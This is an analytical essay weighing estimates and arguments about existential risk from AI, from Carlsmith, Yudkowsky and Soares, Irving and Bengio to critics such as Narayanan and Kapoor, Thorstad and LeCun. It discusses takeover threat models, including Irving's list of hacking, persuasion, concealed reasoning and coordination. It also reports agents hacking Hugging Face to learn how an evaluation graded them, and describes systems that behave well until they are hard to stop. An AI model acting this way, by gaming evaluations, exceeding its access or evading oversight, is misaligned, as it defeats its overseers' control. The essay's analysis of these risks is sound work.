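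A related complaint, which Lifland attributes to Nate Soares, is that disaster could happen in several ways, so it is misleading to present it as a single series of necessary steps. Carlsmith partly agrees. He calls his figure a lower bound, because people might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit all his premises. His estimate also leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using obedient systems to seize power, and this is a large omission for anyone estimating the total risk from AI.

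Another difficulty is that the premises depend on one another. The rule for combining two of them is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The rule does not require A and B to be independent, but the forecaster has to imagine that A is true before estimating B, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this is hard to do fully. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is a deep problem. If it is, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each have a 70% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each averages 40% over the two cases, and multiplying those averages gives 16%. The correct joint probability is 25%, because the two premises tend to be true together. If alignment is difficult, the chance of disempowerment is 62.5%. Using that figure instead of 40% would raise Carlsmith's result from 5.1% to 8.0%.

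Hidden dependence between premises can also make an estimate too high. A trillion-dollar disaster would fulfill the premise about serious damage, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which would make disempowerment less likely than it had seemed beforehand. Carlsmith allows for this when he discusses how societies respond to accidents, so a critic would have to show that he gave it too little weight.

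Arguments with more steps also tend to reach lower probabilities, because people hesitate to give any claim 99%. Six steps at 95% each give 74%, and twelve give 54%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answers that leaving a claim whole also has a danger, because it can hide how many things must be true together. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This agrees with his six-premise version, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of six premises.

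### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that everyone will die if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their institute wants a treaty to prevent anyone from building it. Their claim assumes that someone does, so the fairest comparison is with Carlsmith's last four premises, whose probabilities multiply to 9.9%. For that product to reach 95%, the four probabilities would have to average about 98.7%. The comparison is rough because an APS system could be much less capable than a superintelligence, and greater capability makes disempowerment more likely.

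Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the system's aims from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners with almost no energy in them. The taste for sweetness led people to energy in the environment where it evolved, but stopped doing so reliably once people could make new foods. They argue that an AI system trained to be helpful would likewise acquire drives that match helpfulness during training but diverge from it once the system has far more options.

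They then argue that very few of the aims a system might acquire in this way would be best served by keeping humans alive. Almost any large project can use more energy and materials, some of which people need. People might also switch the system off or build a rival. The system would not have to hate people to act on these reasons. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart systems rearranging the world for their own purposes, so that "we die as a side effect".

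The last part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is that humanity would not get a second attempt. Engineers normally make technology safe by learning from its failures. But developers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to overpower them, and they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can no longer reach to repair a faulty part. Carlsmith's doubts about disempowerment rest largely on the hope that people would respond to earlier failures. If this argument is right, it removes most of the reason for keeping the probability of that premise as low as 40%.

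Soares has since stated the conclusion less absolutely than in the book's title. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, a September 2026 essay for the news site Zeteo, he calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome", which someone who put the probability at 60% could accept. He adds that a weaker view, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence, has gone mainstream among AI researchers. Grace's survey of December 2024 partly supports this claim. Half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance, but their estimates also included permanent disempowerment.

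### Objections to near certainty

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book in 2025. He takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously but does not think the arguments justify the authors' confidence. Among other things, he objects to the comparison with evolution, because evolution could not inspect the creatures it produced or plan their upbringing, whereas developers can choose the training data, watch how a system behaves in many situations and retrain it if they dislike what they see. He also argues that a system might want something slightly different from what its developers intended without wanting to take over. If it disliked risk, it might prefer a modest but reliable bargain with humans to a rebellion that could fail.

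MacAskill also thinks the book relies too heavily on a sudden jump from systems people can control to systems they cannot. If progress is more gradual, developers can study the failures of weaker systems and use those systems to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that there must still be a first system capable of taking over, however small the last step towards it. That is true, but a smaller step makes tests of earlier systems better evidence of how that first system will behave.

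Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, attacks the certainty more directly in *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* (2025). He puts the chance that someone builds superintelligent agents at 90%. If someone does, he gives a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, a 30% chance that more advanced methods also fail, a 40% chance that people do not shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the five estimates gives 2.6%. He points out that putting every step at 90% would still give only 59%.

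His calculation has the same weaknesses as Carlsmith's. If ordinary training fails for some deep reason, more advanced methods could well fail for the same reason, so his 30% for the second failure may be too low. But his point about certainty does not depend on the 2.6%. To be nearly certain of disaster, someone must be nearly certain that every way of preventing it will fail, including those nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect trouble, but MacAskill's objections are plausible enough to rule out near-certainty.

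Those objections are weaker if dangerous systems arrive before anyone has had time to learn from earlier ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was long known for expecting AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He had become much more worried, though "meaningful risk" is well short of near certainty.

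### Irving's estimate of 50%

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He explained his estimate that October in a TIME article, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome and thinks the time to pause is now.

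Irving argues that a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, according to a summary of his essay in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026): hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuading people to act for it; concealing its thoughts from humans, which Irving says the latest models do increasingly often; and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He considers these skills very close to the ones companies deliberately train for.

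Irving's list makes a takeover easier to imagine, because a system that can persuade people does not need a body of its own. Carlsmith is more cautious in his account of how an AI might gain power, noting that developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and experiments, which take time and give people a chance to notice. Having the skills on Irving's list also does not give a system a reason to use them against humanity. Irving recognises this and says the outcome also depends on what AI systems want and what people do.

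He also believes safety research is advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report that draws on the British Express. He thinks most people at the AI laboratories, including their leaders, mean well, but that market pressure keeps pushing them to put speed before caution.

None of these reasons leads specifically to 50%, and Irving says he is not claiming precision. According to Glavred, he concluded some years ago that the probability was between 10% and 90%, could not narrow it further, and eventually decided that the honest choice was the middle. He does not expect his estimate to move outside that range before it is known whether humanity survives.

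Taking the middle is less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on the scale. The midpoint of 10% and 90% is 50% in percentage points, but 30% in multiples (three times 10% and a third of 90%), which is how people usually compare small risks. The ordinary midpoint also changes little when the low estimate becomes much lower. If Irving replaced his 10% with Yann LeCun's 0.01%, a thousand times lower, the midpoint would fall only to 45%. So his 50% mainly reflects how much weight he gives to the pessimists' arguments, and a reader who finds those arguments weaker has no reason to adopt it.

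Irving's more important claim is a prediction that the basic disagreements will not be settled until it is too late to change course. If that is right, waiting for a better estimate is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since they think the decisive test comes only once, but MacAskill expects weaker systems to provide useful evidence earlier.

### Bengio's answers to sceptics

Yoshua Bengio answers the main reasons for dismissing the danger in his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that AI could greatly surpass humans, because human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible and copies of an AI system can already share what they learn far faster than people can by talking. He adds that very intelligent machines would not necessarily be kind, because intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not make those goals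 good. He also does not trust companies to build only well-behaved systems, because their interest in profit can diverge from the public's interest in safety.

Some sceptics compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh any doubt about whether it exists. Bengio thinks the comparison fails because the probabilities are not tiny. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and the argument does not require an infinite loss. This reply depends on how reliable those estimates are, so it will not persuade someone who rejects them altogether.

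Bengio offers people who reject every estimate an argument for caution that does not depend on the numbers. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superhuman system would do what its developers intend, and nobody has shown that such a system would be harmless. He argues that this ignorance is a reason for caution when the possible loss includes everyone's life. It justifies neither a negligible estimate nor one as high as Irving's 50%, let alone the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. How much caution Bengio's argument justifies depends on what would be lost by taking the precautions.

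## The case that the probabilities have no evidential basis

Bengio's argument for caution doesn't depend on a probability, but much of the public debate has been about probabilities. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that when Hubinger and Hinton gave their estimates in September 2026, hardly anyone in the press asked what they were based on. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked that question two years earlier in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and concluded that no forecaster has given governments adequate grounds for any particular figure. They don't object to researchers forecasting existential risk or to companies using the forecasts privately, but they think governments should not base policy on them.

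### Past frequencies and tested theories

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability, and they argue that all three fail for AI. The forecaster can point to how often similar things have happened (induction) or to a reliable model of how the event comes about (deduction). Without either, the forecaster can offer only a personal judgement and a record of good past judgements.

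Insurers estimate a driver's risk by induction from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that choosing a different class might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For existential risk from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. A reader who commented on the essay in AI as Normal Technology proposed using encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the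 Aztecs. Those encounters might suggest what happens once a far more capable AI is pursuing its own aims, but not how likely that situation is to arise.

Data on thousands of events may not help to estimate the chance of a much larger one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously. The pattern has held over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent that sets the curve's steepness also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period the catalogue covers, and over seven orders of magnitude that difference alone can change the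 answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Deduction works when people understand a process well enough to calculate the odds, as they can with a hand of poker. Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impacts are the only existential risk for which something similar is possible. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. Because an impact's energy is related to how often impacts of that size occur, they can estimate how often large ones happen, even though nobody has seen one. Data from nuclear tests, together with some physical assumptions, then indicate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy world agriculture. As titotal notes, this method covers only the natural part of the risk. Nobody has comparable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid.

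No tested theory of this kind exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but they have to guess how much a brain uses. Even a correct date would not show whether people could control the AI. Carlsmith's calculation in the previous section has the form of a deduction, and his multiplication is correct, but his six inputs are his own judgements, so the result is also a judgement.

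There is still evidence about the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This incident is evidence about whether developers can control their systems. But nobody has a tested rule for converting such an incident into a probability of extinction, so two people could agree on every detail of it while one kept an estimate of 1% and the other kept an estimate of 30%.

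### What a forecaster's record can show

Forecasters who rely on judgement disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' written reasons and found speculation rather than quantitative models, including suggestions that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

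A forecaster's good record might be a reason to trust their judgement, but only on similar questions. Predicting many elections correctly would not make someone credible on whether aliens will land within a year. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check. The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This has worked well on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, where there is little new evidence, forecasters in later tournaments will start from the first tournament's published medians.

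They also argue that a forecaster's record cannot show whether that person exaggerates rare risks. Their thought experiment uses two common ways of scoring forecasts. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the same forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not.

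Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below a floor of 1% (ε). F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would each need to make for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score?

G makes mistakes only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total. On those events, its expected loss is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Integrating over the true probabilities gives an average loss across all events of about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, these are 0.000025 and 0.00000033.

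Luck easily hides such small differences. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so after N forecasts the typical effect of chance on the gap between the two averages is √(0.1/N). For F's advantage d to stand out, this has to be much smaller than d, which means:

N must be much larger than 0.1/d²

Under the logarithmic score, d is of order ε², so N is of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, d is of order ε³, so N is of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. These round figures are fair approximations, since with the constants included, a 95% chance requires about 400 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and 2.4 trillion under the Brier score.

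Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That goes too far, because the enormous numbers of forecasts required come from having F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, they get the same score on the 99 in 100 where they agree, so luck on those events cancels out. The table shows roughly how many forecasts F then needs for a 95% chance of outscoring G.

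| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | 400 million | 2.4 trillion |
| Same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Only the events on which F and G disagree | 1,100 | 800 |

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore expose the sort of error Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

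Nobody can run that test on human extinction. Organisers would have to ask about other rare events and assume that skill at forecasting them carries over to AI, an assumption that fails in the example of the aliens. This part of their case therefore depends mostly on the lack of a reference class, and the trillion forecasts add little to it.

### Biases in both directions

If the numbers have no firm basis, they may reflect the habits of the people who give them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this makes them too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can reasonably fear that the change will be terrible. In the smaller AI safety community, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize existential risk, so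 people worried about that risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. Election forecasters who shared a bias would discover it after a few elections, but forecasters of extinction have no such results to correct a shared bias.

In Grace's survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the risk gave the same median estimate as the rest. This partly addresses the concern about bias, but it cannot rule out a bias that all AI researchers share.

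Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has an incentive to report the high end, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Their footnote shows more exactly that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. If someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. Reporting that is not an exaggeration, because it is the probability those beliefs imply. Extinction also reverses the incentive, since nobody would be left to impose the penalty, and a forecaster who cared only about the score would report less than she believed.

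The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. In Karger's study of college graduates, as titotal notes, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when people saw examples of rare events and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Asking for percentages may push estimates up towards whole numbers, while showing examples of very unlikely events may push them down. At least one of the two medians is badly wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which one.

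titotal also describes a kind of false modesty. Somebody who knows nothing about volcanoes might feel that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. People who give AI a few per cent to avoid sounding dogmatic could be making the same mistake.

Other errors lower the estimates. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that would make them feel doomed. Forecasters can also multiply the probabilities of too many doubtful steps. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming Trump had an even chance of surviving each remaining stage of the contest. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking how closely the stages were linked.

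Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set the possibility aside. They argue that high estimates need defending because campaigners use them to justify restrictions. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it cannot show that the estimates are too high overall, which would require knowing how large the upward and downward biases are.

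### Why governments need better reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor expect stronger justification from governments than from private forecasters because governments can force people to obey. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models, for instance, the companies and users harmed by the ban can ask why, and an official who cites only an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% gives them nothing they can check.

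The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) sets out when this standard should be strictest. It says a measure needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that is expected rather than harm that has occurred, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. It points out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action later reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. It also acknowledges that not every precedent supports restraint, since Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

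This part of their case would still have force if the risk turned out to be high. But it covers only the people a restriction would affect. People a developer puts in danger could equally demand reasons they can check. The signatories of the 2023 open letter did roughly that when they asked for well-justified confidence before anyone built more powerful systems. Unreliable forecasts cannot settle which side owes the other a justification.

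### Whether a number is still worth having

The usual defence of P(doom) is that people have to express their uncertainty somehow. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If experts tell a space agency that people are "unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, they could mean 5% or 25%, and the agency might plan differently for each. Alexander adds that some forecasters have shown that such numbers can be accurate. When the group Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, even though each event is unique.

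Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and doubt only that anyone's estimate of the risk from AI is good enough to guide policy. Samotsvety's success cannot remove that doubt, because the group succeeded on questions whose answers became known. Alexander says that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars.

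Alexander also concedes that a probability shows how the possibilities balance but not how much evidence lies behind it, which helps their case. A person would give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin known to be fair and for one that might favour either side. Alexander thinks this is harmless because anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask, but policymakers often don't. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. They describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

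Stating a probability does commit a forecaster in advance. If she gave an event a probability of q, the rules of probability allow its occurrence to multiply her P(doom) by at most 1/q. Suppose hackers use AI to shut down a national power grid for a day. A forecaster who had given this a probability of 80% could raise a P(doom) of 10% to at most 12.5%. One who had given it 1% could raise a P(doom) of one in a million to at most one in ten thousand. If either raised hers further, her earlier numbers must have been inconsistent, and critics could say so. They could not show this about someone who had only called the risk "serious" or "negligible". The test detects only inconsistency, so a forecaster who passes it can still be wrong.

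A stated P(doom) helps show where people disagree and whether they change their minds consistently. It is much less useful in a cost-benefit calculation, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% could determine whether stopping AI development looks worthwhile.

### Uncertainty on both sides

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development were not only unnecessary but "likely to increase x-risk". The most damaging reply came from one of their readers, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a policy would raise it. The objection is correct about that sentence. They could argue, as they later did, that restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure. But "likely" is still a judgement of probability about an unprecedented situation, and they had no more of a reference class for it than Hinton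 has for his 10%. The essay also recommends policies that would be helpful if the risk is negligible, and the same commenter asked why those policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

Another reader imagined that many national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the coming year at about 5%. No government would ignore them just because the figure was unscientific. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they do not want governments to do nothing about AI. They disagree with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023, but praise it for raising the alarm bluntly and without numbers. A warning from informed people deserves attention with or without a percentage. But an unsupported 5% can mislead a government on the harder question of how much to spend or forbid.

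A third commenter raised a problem that the essay had missed. The probability that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody intervenes has a clear meaning. AI has no such baseline, because companies work to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters might therefore give different figures only because they assume different amounts of safety work. Policymakers also need to know how much a given measure would change the risk, and they cannot learn that from a single P(doom).

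### What the authors have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and added a distinction between kinds of uncertainty. They call a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is really zero, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this category. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. Astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. The distinction is a good reason to fund research, but not to discount the danger in the meantime, because a 2% chance that a collision is already certain calls for as much preparation as any other 2% chance of a collision.

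The 2025 essay warns that limiting who can obtain powerful AI "might" make catastrophic risks worse, where in 2024 they wrote "likely". It also says that it is uncertain whether such policies would raise or lower the risks. This more cautious wording fits their scepticism better.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their view of the forecasts themselves. In September 2026, *At a glance*, an index of their work, still listed the 2024 essay among the foundations of their thinking. But in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were studying them. He expects AI's largest effects, good and bad, to take decades rather than months or years.

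## The case that the risk itself is small

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the forecasts doesn't depend on how great the danger is, but in other work they and other critics claim that it is small. They doubt that AI can improve itself explosively, that greater ability would give it power over people, that it would seek such power, or that it could make much progress toward it without anybody noticing.

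### Whether AI can rapidly improve itself

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has good grounds to expect the explosion.

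He warns generally that fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the best-known argument for an explosion in 2014. Bostrom relies on a simple relation:

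rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of each further unit of intelligence

As a system improves, it contributes more effort to its own design. How fast it then improves depends on how difficult further improvement is. The first row of the table uses Bostrom's assumption about that difficulty and starts when the system contributes as much to its design as people do. The other rows start at the same speed and change only the difficulty.

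| As intelligence rises, each further unit becomes | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| easier, in proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| neither easier nor harder | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| harder, in proportion | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

The three cases are fairly close for the first six months, when intelligence grows by 42% to 70%. After a year, it has grown almost fourfold in the first case and has not yet doubled in the third.

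Thorstad thinks progress will get harder, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips are a closer comparison to AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold.

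That figure weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Spread over about 21 doublings, it means each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. If AI systems did the research, progress would speed up as long as each round of improvement raised their output by more than the next round's added difficulty. Thorstad also wrongly concludes that hardware gains became more difficult in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom measures difficulty by the effort each further unit takes, and a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell enormously.

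So Thorstad's case depends on his separate claim that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. He adds that if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, a conclusion few people would accept.

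But whether a gain looks linear can depend on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so these results don't establish how fast intelligence has grown.

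Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he doubts that all of these can become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to superintelligence arriving within days, a possibility Bostrom took seriously. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion lasting several years, because research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade's progress into one year.

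AI engineers now rely heavily on coding agents, as Rendall and colleagues observe, which is some evidence that AI has begun to contribute to its own development. But the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project, and the rest goes on deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. If agents made the coding ten times faster, the project would still take 55% as long as before, so research would go less than twice as fast, even though AI was writing nearly all the code. To show that a self-sustaining explosion had begun, someone would have to find that each generation of systems shortened the wait for the next, after allowing for the extra money and computing power that companies had put in.

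### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

The trouble with units leads some critics to object, more basically, that the people who predict disaster have never said what they expect to grow. Milton Mueller has studied information technology policy for four decades. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) calls artificial general intelligence an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. In a notice about the article from his university, Georgia Tech, he says that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology" because they concentrate on how it works.

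A review of the academic literature gives this complaint some support. In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries and read the 81 that remained after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. Many of the claims were bold and poorly supported. Some writers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and one supposed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered who would own the systems, what infrastructure they would need or how institutions would respond.

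These are fair criticisms of the papers they address, but they mostly don't apply to the arguments in the earlier sections. Carlsmith defines the systems he worries about by their abilities and by whether they make plans. A system could meet that description without being conscious or having any single quality called general intelligence. Bareis and colleagues also reviewed only peer-reviewed journal papers, which excludes Carlsmith's report and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so their review leaves out much of what has persuaded people.

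Mueller's remark about computer scientists is a reason not to defer to Hinton or Bengio on how society would respond to a dangerous system, but it has no bearing on whether the system would be dangerous. It also applies to LeCun, the best-known sceptic, who is a computer scientist.

### Whether ability brings power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable, but deny that capability alone would make it powerful. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, almost entirely because of better tools and institutions rather than better brains. Likewise, an AI system can't do much with its abilities until somebody connects it to machinery, bank accounts or weapons.

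Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly. Inventing a method takes less time than turning it into useful products, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rearranged their buildings and production lines around them. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before people trusted it with important ones, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

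Thorstad makes a related point about arguments, like Carlsmith's, that don't rely on an intelligence explosion. If AI advances more slowly, rival systems have time to appear and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how a single system could come to dominate the world. It would also have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence, and proponents have to explain how these could cause a permanent catastrophe. He points out that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one.

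The best reply is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that use just the access they have been given. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, nobody had given them access to that company's computers. Software can also spread much faster than electric motors did, because the computers it runs on are already in place. A record of reliability in minor tasks is reassuring only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher. Carlsmith worries that a misaligned system would have reason to behave well until it was hard to stop.

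Thorstad's comparison with nuclear weapons is useful against claims of extinction but less useful against claims of permanent disempowerment. People who survived a nuclear war could rebuild once the attacks ended, but an AI system that had gained control might continue to act against survivors.

### Whether an intelligent machine would want to dominate

LeCun argues that machines would want to dominate only if people built that desire into them, because they lack the evolutionary history that shaped humans. Humans are a social species, in which seeking status helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and he thinks this is why people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate. Orangutans are also highly intelligent, but they live largely alone and show much less desire to dominate. The most intelligent people don't generally seek power over everyone else either. He proposes giving machines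 fixed objectives and guardrails.

This argument is a good answer to anybody who imagines a machine that craves power, but not to Carlsmith, whose systems seek power as a means to other goals, whether or not they care about status. LeCun's guardrails would help if developers could specify them correctly and be sure that training had instilled them, but alignment researchers are still trying to work out how to do that.

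The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that this problem is easier than it sounds. Developers can run a neural network on any input, copy it, and alter every connection inside it, whereas a parent or an employer can influence a person only from outside, with rewards, punishments and advice. Training strengthens the connections that led to good outputs and weakens those that led to bad ones. Belrose and Pope think this makes a hidden plan unlikely, because it would use up the network's capacity without improving the outputs that training rewards.

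Their argument works best when developers can tell good outputs from bad ones. If nobody can check a system's work, training will reward whatever looks good. Developers can also alter every connection without knowing what any of them does. Even so, Belrose and Pope give a reason to lower the probability that alignment is difficult. Someone they persuaded might cut Carlsmith's 40% for that premise to 10%, which would reduce his overall estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

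Neither LeCun nor Belrose and Pope assume that AI will stay weak, so greater capability alone doesn't count against either argument. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the claim that trained systems are easy to steer. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's claim, because the agents were apparently trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which is very different from wanting to rule people.

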